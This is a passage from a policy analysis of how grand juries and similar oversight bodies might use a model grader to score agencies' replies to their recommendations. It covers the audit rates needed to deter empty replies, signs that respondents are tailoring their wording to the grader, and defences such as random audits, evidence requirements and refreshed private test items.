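- Acting pays 5 − 4 = 1.
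- Rewording pays 5 − 1 − 15q = 4 − 15q.

Acting yields more than an empty reply when 1 > 4 − 15q, which means when q, the share of replies the body checks, is above 20%. An empty reply yields 2.5 on average if the body checks 10% of replies, and −0.5 if it checks 30%.

In general, the body has to check more than

(cost of acting − cost of rewording) / (value of passing + penalty)

of the replies. The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

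| Assumption | Share the body must check |
|---|---|
| As above | More than 20% |
| Acting costs 2 instead of 4 | More than 7% |
| Checks expose only half of the empty replies they cover | More than 40% |
| The department loses the good grade but pays no penalty | More than 60% |

Few grand juries could check 60% of replies. The main penalty they can impose is bad publicity, which may be very slight if the local newspaper has closed.

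The checks must also be fair to departments that did the work. Suppose 40% of completed actions leave no trace in public records, and the body treats missing evidence as proof of an empty reply. If it checks 20% of replies, a department that acts has an expected gain of 1 − 0.20 × 0.40 × 15 = −0.2. The department would do better to write an empty reply, which would still have an expected gain of 1.

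The example also leaves out honest refusal. On a scale that measures responsiveness, a refusal with a specific reason gets a good grade, so a department could refuse, give up 1 and keep 4. It would act only if it lost more than 3 in other ways by refusing publicly, such as by angering voters. A responsiveness grade can therefore encourage departments to be candid, but any pressure to act has to come from people who read the refusal.

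### Signs that respondents are adapting

An oversight body can look for adaptation by comparing the grader's results with fresh human grades and with checks on what respondents did.

| What changed | Grader's results | Fresh human grades | Verified action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents are doing more | Rise | Rise | Rises |
| They are describing the same action more clearly | Rise | Rise | Stays the same |
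| They have learned wording that the grader likes | Rise | Stay the same | Stays the same |

The human grades used to check the grader must come from new replies. If the grader agreed with reviewers on 86% of replies when it was introduced, it will probably keep scoring about 86% on those same replies, because they were written before anyone had adapted to it. A fall to 78% on this year's replies would be a warning, though a new form or a new group of reviewers could also cause it. Skilful drafting can also impress human reviewers, so the oversight body can't rule out empty wording until it has checked whether respondents acted. Those checks will come months or years after the grades.

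The oversight body could run a more sensitive test by looking only at newly earned credit, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. It would take the respondents whose replies include a date this year but did not last year, and have people check whether each date is attached to a definite action. If half of the new dates are for "a review of options", respondents have probably learned to satisfy the date rule without committing themselves.

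An association of grand juries could test whether the grader changes replies by randomly choosing some counties to start using it a year before the others. If replies become longer and more uniform in both groups, the more likely cause is something else, such as a new drafting tool. No known published study has measured how public institutions change their replies after an oversight body introduces a model grader.

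### Defences and what they cost

Random human audits are the most direct defence. They have to include replies with good grades, since these will include any empty replies that were wrongly graded well. For 1,000 replies, checking one in five at two hours each would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The oversight body could check a larger share of replies on serious matters, such as medical care in the jail, as long as every reply has some chance of being checked.

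The body can also require evidence from any respondent that claims to have finished the work. If Tuolumne's Board had been required to attach the insurance report, it could not have claimed to have one. This requirement shifts some of the burden to respondents, and it would be heaviest for small agencies. Some evidence, such as inmates' medical records, can't be made public. A reply due within 60 days may also come too early for any results, in which case the respondent could state what record will exist and when. The evidence should show results, unlike the written procedure the IRS used to close its security commitment.

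Private test items help the oversight body check whether its grader still works. These are human-graded replies, including some that are well written but empty. The body has to add new examples every year because old ones won't contain the latest evasions. Outsiders can't verify an accuracy figure calculated from secret replies, so the body could publish each year's items once it has replaced them.

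Keeping the grading rules secret is a weaker defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that people can often infer a rule from its results, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. The small fire district would have to guess at rules that a large county could learn by hiring a former juror. A respondent would also find it hard to contest a published grade without knowing which rule it had broken.

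To give fair notice, the body must publish its scale, the rule for each grade and the evidence it expects. A respondent could then use a commercial model to build a fairly good copy of the grader, even without the exact prompt. The body can still keep private its test items and the list of replies it will audit. It can announce that it will check one reply in five, because a department that knows the rate still can't tell whether the body will check its own reply.
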